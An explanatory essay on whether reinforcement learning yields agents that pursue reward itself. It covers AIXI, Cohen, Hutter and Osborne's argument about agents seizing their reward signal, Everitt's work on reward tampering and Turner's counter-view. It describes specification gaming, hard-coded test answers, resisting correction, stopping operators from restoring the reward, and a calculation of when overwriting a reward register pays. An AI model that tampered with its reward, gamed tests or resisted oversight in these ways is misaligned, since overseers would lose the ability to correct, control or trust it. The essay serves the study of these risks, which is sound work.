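# When reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward

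## What reward does in training, and what would count as a reward maximizer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning. A system acts, a scoring process assigns a number called a reward to what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

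A system can collect a great deal of reward without trying to, although the word "reward" suggests something the system is after and textbooks often write as if it were. Murphy (2024), for example, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the agent the goal of maximizing the sum of expected rewards. Whether a trained system comes to pursue reward, and under what conditions, is disputed in AI safety research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain the practical worry. A system that tries to satisfy its grader (whatever assigns the score: a test suite, a learned reward model or a person) looks just like a system that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The two behave differently where oversight is missing or flawed, which is where developers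 most need the system to work as intended.

### Policies, returns and values

At each step the system receives a description of its situation, the state $s$, and picks an action $a$. The policy, $\pi$, maps states to actions. In modern systems it is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or one attempt at a programming problem. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the record of an episode's states and actions.

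After each action the environment, meaning everything outside the policy, returns a reward $r$. The sum of the rewards over the episode is the return, $R(\tau)$. Many methods multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Often the only reward comes at the end, when a grader scores the whole answer.

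The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onward. A chess player about to deliver checkmate has received no reward yet, but the position has a high value. Many training methods learn a value estimator, called a critic, alongside the policy.

Methods also differ in whether they look ahead. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the workings of the environment, meaning that the system can work out what would follow from one action, then return to the same state and try another. Model-based methods plan with such a model, while model-free methods have to continue from whatever state the last action produced. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is model-based and uses the rules of the game as its model. Dyna, a method from around 1990, learns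 its model from experience. Moerland and colleagues add that the reward function is technically part of the model too, and is usually easy to learn because it outputs a single number. So a planner may well contain a component that predicts reward, while a model-free policy may not.

(The vocabulary is unlucky here. A language model is a model of text. Training one with the method described next still counts as model-free, because nothing in the procedure simulates the consequences of an action before taking it.)

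### Reward as a multiplier

Policy gradient methods raise the average return, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, by nudging $\theta$ in whichever direction increases it. Finding that direction takes a short derivation, which Murphy sets out in full. The return of a particular trajectory does not depend on $\theta$. What depends on $\theta$ is how often the trajectory occurs, and so the slope of $J$ is a sum over trajectories of each return times the slope of that trajectory's probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the sum back into an average over episodes. And the probability of a trajectory is a long product, in which some factors come from the policy and the others from the environment's responses. The logarithm makes the product a sum, the environment's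 terms do not contain $\theta$, and they drop out. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)=\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k|s_k).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes that the current policy produces; in practice the trainer runs a batch of them. $\nabla_\theta$ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions of this episode more probable. $R(\tau)$ is a number that multiplies it. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs an episode, computes the product inside the brackets, multiplies it by a small step size and adds the result to the parameters. A large return makes the episode's actions much more likely, while a negative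 return makes them less likely, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the result the foundation of almost all policy optimization algorithms. Two of its descendants, PPO and GRPO, dominate the literature on language models. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt.

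A policy can learn from rewards that it never receives as input. For example, a policy with one parameter (in the usual logistic form) might choose between two actions, left and right, and currently go left 20% of the time. With a step size of 0.5, a reward of 1 for going left raises the probability of going left to about 27%. A reward of 10 would instead raise it to about 93%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 20%. The trainer's code could keep all these rewards in a file that the policy never reads, and the policy would learn the same thing.

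The absolute size of the reward doesn't matter much either, because only the differences between episodes affect the average update. Murphy shows that a trainer can subtract a fixed baseline from every return without changing that update, since the probabilities of all the possible actions sum to one and the slope of a constant is zero. A scheme that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure therefore pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as one that gives 0.5 and −0.5.

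In the simple form above, the same multiplier applies to every action in the episode, whether or not the action helped. A standard refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. When a language model reasons in text before it answers, the tokens of the reasoning are also actions, so a good score makes them all more likely, including any about the grader.

A policy's input can include the reward, though it doesn't have to. A video game may show the score on the screen, and a coding agent may run the tests itself and read the output. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it about how people train and grade language models. The formula allows a policy to use such information but does not require it.

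### The objective of the algorithm and the objective of the policy

The training algorithm has an objective in the sense that it estimates the slope of $J$ and follows it uphill. The policy does not automatically acquire this objective. It is a function from situations to probabilities, and whether it computes anything about reward depends on what the updates have built. In policy gradient training, the algorithm chooses the policy, whereas Murphy describes the agent as choosing a policy to maximize reward.

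A policy that was just a lookup table, with one good action stored for every situation that came up in training, could earn high reward without representing the concept of reward at all. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model to ask when training favours reward-seeking reasoning, raises this extreme case and therefore treats it as an open question whether reward-seeking would emerge even in training runs of unlimited length.

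Less extreme policies can have their own objective, meaning that one description of what they aim at predicts their behaviour even when circumstances change. That objective may differ from the algorithm's. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The algorithm was maximizing coins collected, but the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, because doing so had always led it to the coin during training.

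The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, follows the field's convention of placing the computation of reward in the agent's environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily." This works well for drawing diagrams, but on a real computer a program computes the reward, and a capable agent with access to the machine may be able to change that program.

### Three definitions of a reward maximizer

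Researchers who ask whether a system maximizes reward have had at least three properties in mind.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour but doesn't generally become its goal. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. This test depends only on behaviour, so an agent could pass it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

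Under a stricter definition, based on mechanism, an explicit reward maximizer represents its reward, or the process that assigns it, and chooses actions for their predicted effect on that reward. *Physics of RL* uses a looser version of this definition, in which a reward-seeker is a model that habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward, across a range of environments, and then acts on that reasoning. The post deliberately leaves open how the model conceives of reward. The model might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number at a certain location in memory. An agent pursuing one of these targets could be indifferent to the others.

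Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and adjusts what it does to fit its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. They measure this by how much the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader are changed and everything else is held fixed. They count the reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation and the monitor that watches a system in use as graders. They also expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so that one model may seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. The definition covers both terminal reward-seekers, which treat approval as an end, and instrumental ones, which pursue approval to protect something else, for instance to avoid a modification that would change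 their goals.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, whose work Højmark and colleagues discuss, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. A model can reason this way at length and then ignore what the grader prefers.

Specification gaming means earning reward through a solution the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. In the classic case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to keep looping through the same targets for points and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking because nothing suggests that the agent had any notion of a grader. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward, for example by overwriting the scoring function so that it always returns the maximum. People call both "reward hacking", which causes a lot of confusion.

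Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, drew a useful grid in the discussion under *Physics of RL*. The post had contrasted policies that merely take high-reward actions with policies that think about the grading process and optimize for it. Byrnes objected that this contrast combines two separate questions: whether the system plans with foresight, and whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as a part of the world that it could change. In his example, a person who wants to be healthier builds a powerful agent whose reward is computed from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Byrnes himself said that the outcomes are caricatures.

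| | Treats the reward process as fixed | Treats the reward process as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with foresight | Bides its time, then forces the user into endless cardio training and stops anyone from intervening | Bides its time, then seizes its own reward signal, sets it as high as it will go and fortifies it |
| Acts without foresight | Happens to game the measurements a little; training reinforces this, until coercing the user is a settled habit | Happens to alter its reward signal a little; training reinforces this, until it reliably sets the signal high and keeps others away |

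Specification gaming is in the left column and reward tampering is in the right, but the definitions of a reward maximizer don't follow that division. The agent at the bottom right passes Turner's test because it takes reward and leaves the task undone. However, it is not an explicit reward maximizer, and it need not have any beliefs about a grader that an experimenter could change. The planner at the top left may well be an explicit reward maximizer if it predicts the health formula's output and uses that prediction to choose actions, even though it never considers tampering with the formula.

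### A coding agent rewarded when its tests pass

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on programming problems. A test suite runs on each submission, and a script writes a 1 to a log if all the tests pass and a 0 otherwise. The trainer reads the log and updates the policy. Three different policies could come out of this. One wants working code, one wants passing tests, and one wants the number in the log to be high. ("Wants" is shorthand for what a policy's choices keep tracking when circumstances change.)

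As long as the tests are thorough and the policies can't tamper with the log, the code works exactly when the tests pass, and the tests pass exactly when the log shows a 1. All three policies submit working code and earn full reward. The multiplier in the update is the same for each, so the score alone does not make training favor one over another. The policies behave differently only when working code, passing tests and a logged 1 no longer coincide.

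| Situation | Wants working code | Wants passing tests | Wants the reward number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, log out of reach | Submits working code | Submits working code | Submits working code |
| The tests check only three inputs | Writes a function that works on every input | Hard-codes three answers if that is easier | Hard-codes three answers if that is easier |
| One test expects a wrong answer | Writes correct code and fails the test | Returns the wrong answer | Returns the wrong answer |
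| The agent can write to the log | Leaves the log alone | Leaves the log alone | Writes a 1, whatever the tests show |
| The tests run but nobody logs a score | Submits working code | Makes the tests pass | Has no reason to do either |

In the second and third rows, where the tests are poor, the test-passing policy and the reward-number policy do the same thing. Hard-coded answers, a familiar problem with coding models, are therefore weak evidence that a model pursues reward itself. Højmark and colleagues use a setting much like the third row. They add an impossible test to every problem, so no honest program can pass all the tests, and a model that does pass them has gamed the specification. Finding out whether the model pursues the reward number would require a case like the last two rows, but developers have good reasons to keep models from accessing the log.

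The definitions also classify the test-passing policy differently. If it works out what a hidden test suite checks and writes its code to match, Højmark and colleagues would call it reward-seeking, since the test suite is its grader. The result of Turner's test depends on what one calls the task. If the task is to write working code, the policy gives up the task for the reward in the third row. If the task is to pass the tests, it gives up the reward for the task in the fourth row, because it could write itself a 1 and does not. Whether it is an explicit reward maximizer depends on whether the network represents the tests as the thing that scores it or simply as part of the job, and it may never be possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

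The table leaves out a fourth candidate. A policy could have working code as its goal, predict that a 0 would lead the trainer to change the policy, and so return the wrong answer in the third row to preserve its goal. During training, this policy seeks reward instrumentally. Given a lasting choice outside training between working code and a high number, it would choose working code. It therefore fails Turner's test, although someone who had seen only its training runs would expect it to pass.

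### What is public about frontier training

Only an outline of how laboratories train their strongest models in 2026 is public. They first pretrain a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, and then apply reinforcement learning at large scale. The graders in the last stage include learned reward models, which developers fit to human or AI judgements of quality, and automatic checks such as test suites and known answers to mathematical problems. Murphy lists PPO, GRPO and a handful of variants as the algorithms for this stage, all of which work without a model of the environment. A learned reward model is only a proxy, which *Lecture 9* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback describes as "at best correlated with downstream quality". Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints from one such run, the capabilities-focused training of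 OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and report that the leading laboratories are still scaling up reinforcement learning massively. Closed laboratories disclose little more about their algorithms, including which update rule they use, whether they train a critic alongside the policy, whether they use search during training, or how they combine their graders. Anyone who infers a frontier model's goals from its training algorithm therefore relies partly on published methods that the laboratory may not be using.

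## The view that planning agents maximize reward by construction

Policy gradient methods use reward only to update the policy, but other designs also use it to choose actions. A planning agent predicts where each course of action would lead, adds up the reward it expects along the way, and takes the course with the largest total. The designer programs this agent to maximize reward, so the view doesn't depend on training to produce that goal. The design leaves open what the agent will take its reward to be. People who hold this view expect a capable enough planner to work out that its reward comes from some piece of equipment, and then to take control of the equipment.

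### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed the purest example around 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and nobody could run it, because no computer can carry out the calculation it calls for. At step $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. It plans as far as a final step $m$ and chooses its action by

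$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is any program that makes $U$ output the percepts $e_1\ldots e_m$ when it receives the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Its weight halves with every extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. Programs that fail to reproduce what AIXI has already seen get none. The sums further left average over the percepts that might come next, and the maximizations between them reflect the assumption that AIXI will pick its later actions by the same rule.

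Everything that AIXI values is inside the square brackets, which contain only rewards. Observations matter only as evidence about which program is right. If two futures deliver the same rewards, AIXI is indifferent between them, even if it wins its chess games in one and seizes the computer that keeps the score in the other. AIXI is therefore an explicit reward maximizer by definition. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses the same kind of objective over a shorter horizon, defining the value of a policy as the expected reward over one episode, given the policy, a model of the world and the history so far.

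Planners that people can build replace the ideal parts with learned ones. One network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and another, the reward model, predicts the reward in each state. The planner simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. (AlphaZero is a more complicated case because its search relies on a learned value estimate.) A developer can do something cruder with a language model by drawing many answers, scoring each with a learned reward model and returning the one with the highest score. All these systems maximize predicted reward, which may differ from actual reward depending on what the reward model has learned to predict.

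### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne took up that problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

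Two hypotheses now fit everything the agent has observed. Under the first, $\mu^{dist}$, reward is the number on the box, and the way to get more is to improve the world. Under the second, $\mu^{prox}$, reward is whatever number the camera records. The designers want the agent to believe the first, but nothing in its data favours it. The agent can test the two hypotheses by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. Because the agent's reward does come from the camera, the test will support $\mu^{prox}$. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it.

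The paper's authors wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The danger arises because the agent guards its reward signal, and more resources always make that signal a little safer. According to the University of Oxford's news item on the work, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

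### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defended one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk).

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.* Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist if it were worse at guessing the causes of the depression. The environment includes whatever produces the reward, so the agent will form hypotheses about that too.
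2. *It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.* Cohen knows of exceptions, including an agent that plans for the worst hypothesis it finds plausible, and perhaps one whose training keeps it close to an imitation of human behaviour.
3. *It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.* Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards probably does have one. "Reward comes from winning" takes far less to specify than a world with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Cohen expects the bias to be small in agents that do economically useful work, since they have to model the real world anyway.
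4. *It can test the difference, and the test is cheap.* An agent that plans only a few steps ahead finds any experiment expensive. An agent that has stopped observing its reward cannot experiment at all, and Cohen admits that the paper should have listed the possibility of a test and its cost as separate assumptions.
5. *If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough actions available can probably manage it.* The achievement in question is control over the reward. Cohen thinks that sealing the AI and its human operator in a box together for the length of an episode might supply such an argument.
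6. *A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one at a game it is possible to win.* The game is keeping people from getting the signal back.

Cohen also estimated probabilities, deliberately erring toward optimism. Cohen gave a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, and a 30% chance that the assumption that agents lose little by running tests fails for at least 30% of them. But Cohen gave only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by incautious developers would violate at least one of the six assumptions. These numbers are one person's judgement, but they help show which assumptions the argument's own author finds weakest, namely those about how agents learn and what they lose by experimenting.

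### When tampering pays

The reward a planner loses by running the experiment matters a lot, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a planner earns an average reward of 0.7 per step by working. It could instead overwrite the register in the computer's memory that holds the reward, which takes two steps during which it earns nothing. After that, it earns 1 per step if reward is whatever the register shows, or 0 if reward is really for doing the task, because it has stopped working. Let $p$ be the probability that the planner gives to the register hypothesis.

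Over $n$ steps, working earns $0.7n$ and tampering earns $p(n-2)$ on average. The planner tampers only if

$$p>\frac{0.7\,n}{n-2}.$$

The threshold is 7/8 with 10 steps to go and 700/998, or about 0.70, with 1,000 steps. With six steps or fewer, tampering is never the better choice, even for a planner that is certain of the register hypothesis. The threshold never drops below 0.7, so a planner that gives the hypothesis a lower probability than that will keep working however far ahead it looks.

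This assumes that the planner must commit to a plan in advance. If it can instead check the first reward after overwriting the register and go back to work when that reward is 0, a failed test loses only three steps of work, worth 2.1 in reward. The average return from testing is then $p(n-2)+(1-p)\cdot 0.7(n-3)$, which is higher than the return from working when $p>2.1/(0.3n+0.1)$.

| Steps left | Probability needed if it must commit | Probability needed if it can test and go back |
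|---|---|---|
| 6 | Never tampers | Never tampers |
| 10 | 87.5% | 68% |
| 100 | 71% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.7% |

Over 1,000 steps, a planner that gives the register hypothesis a 1% chance will run the test. This is why Cohen needs only a weak assumption about bias. The agent only has to consider it possible, even if unlikely, that its reward is the register, and have plenty of time left to benefit if that is true. The example makes tampering unrealistically safe, though. If the operators notice a failed attempt and shut the agent down, it gets no further reward, and the thresholds return to those in the middle column.

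### Which assumptions critics reject

Most of the criticism targets the first assumption. Researchers who side with Turner reply that an advanced agent won't form hypotheses about where reward comes from, because it won't be trying to maximize reward. They also expect trained systems to settle on something like $\mu^{dist}$. Cohen answers that an agent may well consider $\mu^{dist}$, but that showing it considers nothing else would require a further argument.

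On the first assumption, Cohen asks the critics to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the scores from its early attempts to learn what produces a high score, and then do more of that. Cohen considers this deliberate optimization of reward, and argues that an agent that found the strategy effective in games would consider it elsewhere and discover that it works there too. The critics reply that people manage new games without deliberately optimizing reward, by starting from a general idea of what counts as success and adjusting it to each game.

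A commenter on the essay had a better objection, arguing that a monk could study carefully where reward comes from and still be seeking something else. Likewise, someone who plays a video game to win wants a high score, but not one that comes from cheating. Cohen replied that the prediction doesn't depend on ultimate motives. If Edward Snowden tried to walk into the White House, anyone could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in.

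That reply works only if the agent would accept reward from any source. The honest player behaves exactly like a reward maximizer except when it has a chance to cheat, which is the case in dispute. The video game argument therefore gives good reason to think that a highly capable policy must *model* its reward, but it does not settle whether such a policy would take control of the reward signal. The objection does not apply to AIXI, because its formula cannot express a preference about how reward arrives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is strong for agents that choose by expected reward, but much weaker as an argument that training will produce such agents.

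Another commenter accepted that advanced agents might intervene in their reward but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. That dispute is about what an agent would do to protect the reward signal, so it doesn't affect the claim that a planner would pursue the signal.

### Bengio and Herd

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar case for general readers in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He starts with an AI that already seeks reward and can access the computer that assigns it, leaving out the competing hypotheses. The AI's best move is to reprogram that computer to give it the maximum reward from then on. People might restore the original program, so a good plan must also include a way to stop them.

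Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study dopamine and decision-making in the brain, thinks that a system will optimize reward if it chooses the actions with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and is smart enough to estimate those rewards fairly accurately. According to Herd, Turner's opposite conclusion holds for model-free methods but is little help in understanding the systems that people should worry about most.

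Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan ahead and yet sacrifice themselves for others. Most people also say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give them a lifetime of simulated bliss. Herd argues that humans do optimize reward, but badly. In Herd's account, people imagine the grief of the family they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs their rough estimate of the pleasure they would gain, and someone who estimated more accurately would be more inclined to enter. Another participant in the discussion replied that very rational and capable people often choose against their own reward when it conflicts with what they hold dearest. Even if cleverer people did lean slightly toward reward, that would be a weak reason to call it their target.

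Herd presented this as theory, without experimental results that test it directly. The human evidence doesn't settle much either way, because the dispute is partly about how far the brain chooses actions by adding up predicted reward. The first of Herd's two conditions also nearly assumes the conclusion, since little remains to be proved once a system picks whichever action has the highest estimated reward and its estimates are accurate. The harder question is whether anyone builds such systems, or whether training produces them. The published algorithms for training frontier language models are model-free. Herd expects developers to turn language models into agents with explicit goals, but those developers could choose a goal other than reward.

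### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Even a true planner may have no incentive to rewrite its reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) traced this incentive to a design choice, namely which reward function the planner uses to evaluate the futures it simulates.

Write $S_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function installed in the machine at that time. The reward that the agent receives is then $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. A planner at time $k$ could maximize either of two sums:

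$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The sum on the left is a prediction of the future signal. Installing a function that gives higher rewards changes $\Theta_t$ at later times and raises the total, so the planner has a reason to do it. In the sum on the right, the planner judges every imagined future by its current function. Its action can't change that function, which was in place before the planner chose the action. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function) and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

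Suppose the planner with the register scores futures using its current reward function, which gives credit for finished work. When it considers overwriting the register, it predicts a future in which the work isn't done and scores that future 0 per step, whatever number the register would show. Working therefore scores higher than overwriting, whether the planner looks ahead 10 steps or 1,000.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward function they first install mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. Two tiles also flip the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. The best strategy for a planner that predicts the future signal is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

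A planner that scores futures with its present function leaves those tiles alone, but it may still avoid the user. If it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a future in which it collects diamonds scores poorly under its present function. If it plans as though its function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

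The paper proves such claims with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from the agent's decisions, through the things they affect, to the rewards it optimizes. If no path of arrows runs from a decision through the reward function to those rewards, the agent cannot gain by changing the function. The method can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

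The guarantee also depends on the world matching the diagram. For instance, the reward function must influence the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the planner might have an incentive to rewrite it to convince them that the planner will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues analyze only what follows from optimizing a given objective, and set aside whether a trained network would adopt that objective.

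### The kinds of tampering that remain

Current-RF optimization leaves several problems unsolved. A planner that foresees the effects of correction still tries to prevent it, and Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as a form of tampering.

Any of these planners may also feed its reward function false information. A self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. In both cases the reward function is intact but gives a high score to false input. The paper in front of the camera in Cohen's thought experiment is the same kind of tampering, so current-RF optimization does not by itself answer Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument.

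Everitt and colleagues favour a remedy from Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2012 that the reward function should score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that knows it has taped pictures over its lens doesn't believe it has collected any diamonds. However, the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and they have to keep track of the task. Cohen calls the solution unworkable in general because it would require designers to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. That overstates what Everitt and colleagues ask for, since they allow for unknown environments as long as observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. But they leave for future experiments the question of whether anyone can train a reward function to interpret an agent's beliefs reliably.

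Finally, Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave specification gaming unsolved, so the planner can still exploit a reward function that was wrong from the start.

Learned reward models complicate this view, because the present reward function is then a network trained on past rewards. If the network keeps learning from whatever the register shows, one accidental overwrite could teach it to predict high reward for overwriting, and the planner would start to seek it out. Freezing the network prevents this. But finished work and a high number in the register went together throughout training, so the network's prediction for an overwritten register depends on how it generalized. Cohen expects an agent that remains unsure which of the two is rewarded, and can no longer observe its reward, to pursue both. In the thought experiment, it would hold a 1 in front of the camera and also work to raise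 the number on the box.

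## The view that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the goal

Planning agents pursue reward because their designers built them to. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, argued that policy gradient training generally won't produce policies that do the same. He pointed out that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained system's goal, and he predicted that systems trained this way won't come to value reward above other things. He was responding to forecasts of disaster, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, that seemed to him to assume trained systems would have reward as their goal.

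### What a reward strengthens

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that an evening with friends will be fun, that the shop is nearby, that a slice near the mouth is for biting. Because none of these thoughts is about reward, the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but no more inclined to pursue reward itself.

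If someone had instead been thinking "this will set off my reward circuitry", the reward would strengthen that thought too, and after enough repetitions they might care about reward for its own sake. But the thought would get only part of the credit, because the person also had to think about where the shop was. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", a term with no connotation of pleasure.

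*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a habit that reward left behind in OpenAI's models. OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up apparently obsessed with goblins. The models didn't need to be pursuing high scores to behave this way, because they had learned a habit that used to accompany those scores.

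The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner corrected this, because an update can also create computations that weren't there. The correction costs the argument something: a policy that starts with no thoughts about reward could still acquire them. What remains is a claim about which changes come easily. To a first approximation, one update on action $a$ in situation $s$, with reward $R$ and step size $\eta$, changes the probability of another action $a'$ in another situation $s'$ by

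$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')\approx\eta R\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The dot product is large when the two behaviours depend on the same parameters in the same way. (It is closely related to the neural tangent kernel, which Turner cites here.) Someone who already runs from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run from large furry animals in general. A behaviour hardly changes if it shares no parameters with what the policy was doing when the reward arrived.

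### The robot and the button

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash, bins and distances, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, which would make it do so more in future, but nothing in its history gives it a reason to want that.

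A toy model shows how much depends on what the robot was thinking when it was rewarded. Suppose the log-odds that it does something are a sum of weights, one for each consideration in favour. All the weights start at zero, and each reward raises the weights of the active considerations equally. The policy gradient formula gives this update for such a simple policy. Training stops when the robot does its task 95% of the time. Somebody then offers it the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, between reward without the task and the task without reward.

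| Training | Considerations active in training | Chance of choosing the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trash only | "This puts trash away" | 5% |
| Trash only | The same, plus "this will bring reward" | 50% |
| Ten different tasks | One for the task at hand, plus "this will bring reward" | 92% |
| Ten different tasks | The same two, plus "this is what I was asked to do" | 47% |

The first row is Turner's robot. In the second row, the prediction of reward starts with a weight of zero, so it has no influence at first, but it is active when the reward arrives and gets half the credit. Thoughts about reward therefore don't have to guide a policy's actions already for training to reinforce them, though the simplest version of Turner's argument suggests that they must. It may be enough that the policy has them. Turner considers this possibility, but regards such a new link between a prediction and an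 action as only one of many things that training could build.

Breadth of training makes the biggest difference. In the third row, each of the ten tasks slightly strengthens its own consideration, and all ten strengthen the prediction of reward. Turner concedes in the essay that on a broad curriculum, mazes and sonnets may both reinforce reward-based thinking, while each specific skill is reinforced only by its own task. He replies that other motives would produce the same decisions. The last row supports this, because a general motive to do as asked receives exactly as much credit as the motive to get reward. A real network is more complicated than a sum of three weights, and which considerations are active in it has to be determined empirically.

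In 2022, Turner was addressing why a robot wouldn't think about reward early on, and he asked in reply why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". The comparison is weak because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does, and stops being blue when the trainer moves the robot to another room, whereas a correct prediction of reward is useful in every room.

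The robot might also hit the button by accident while exploring, and would then be more likely to hit it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. That's sensible for a button, but a coding agent often works on the same machine as its tests from the start. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, if only to stop people from changing its values, which Pope classes as power-seeking.

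### Selecting for something and getting it

Many people argue that because training favours the policies that earn the most reward, it will end with policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people aim at inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism's genes in its own descendants and those of its relatives. Evolution selected for this fitness, but it produced people who care about food, friends and children, and who use contraception.

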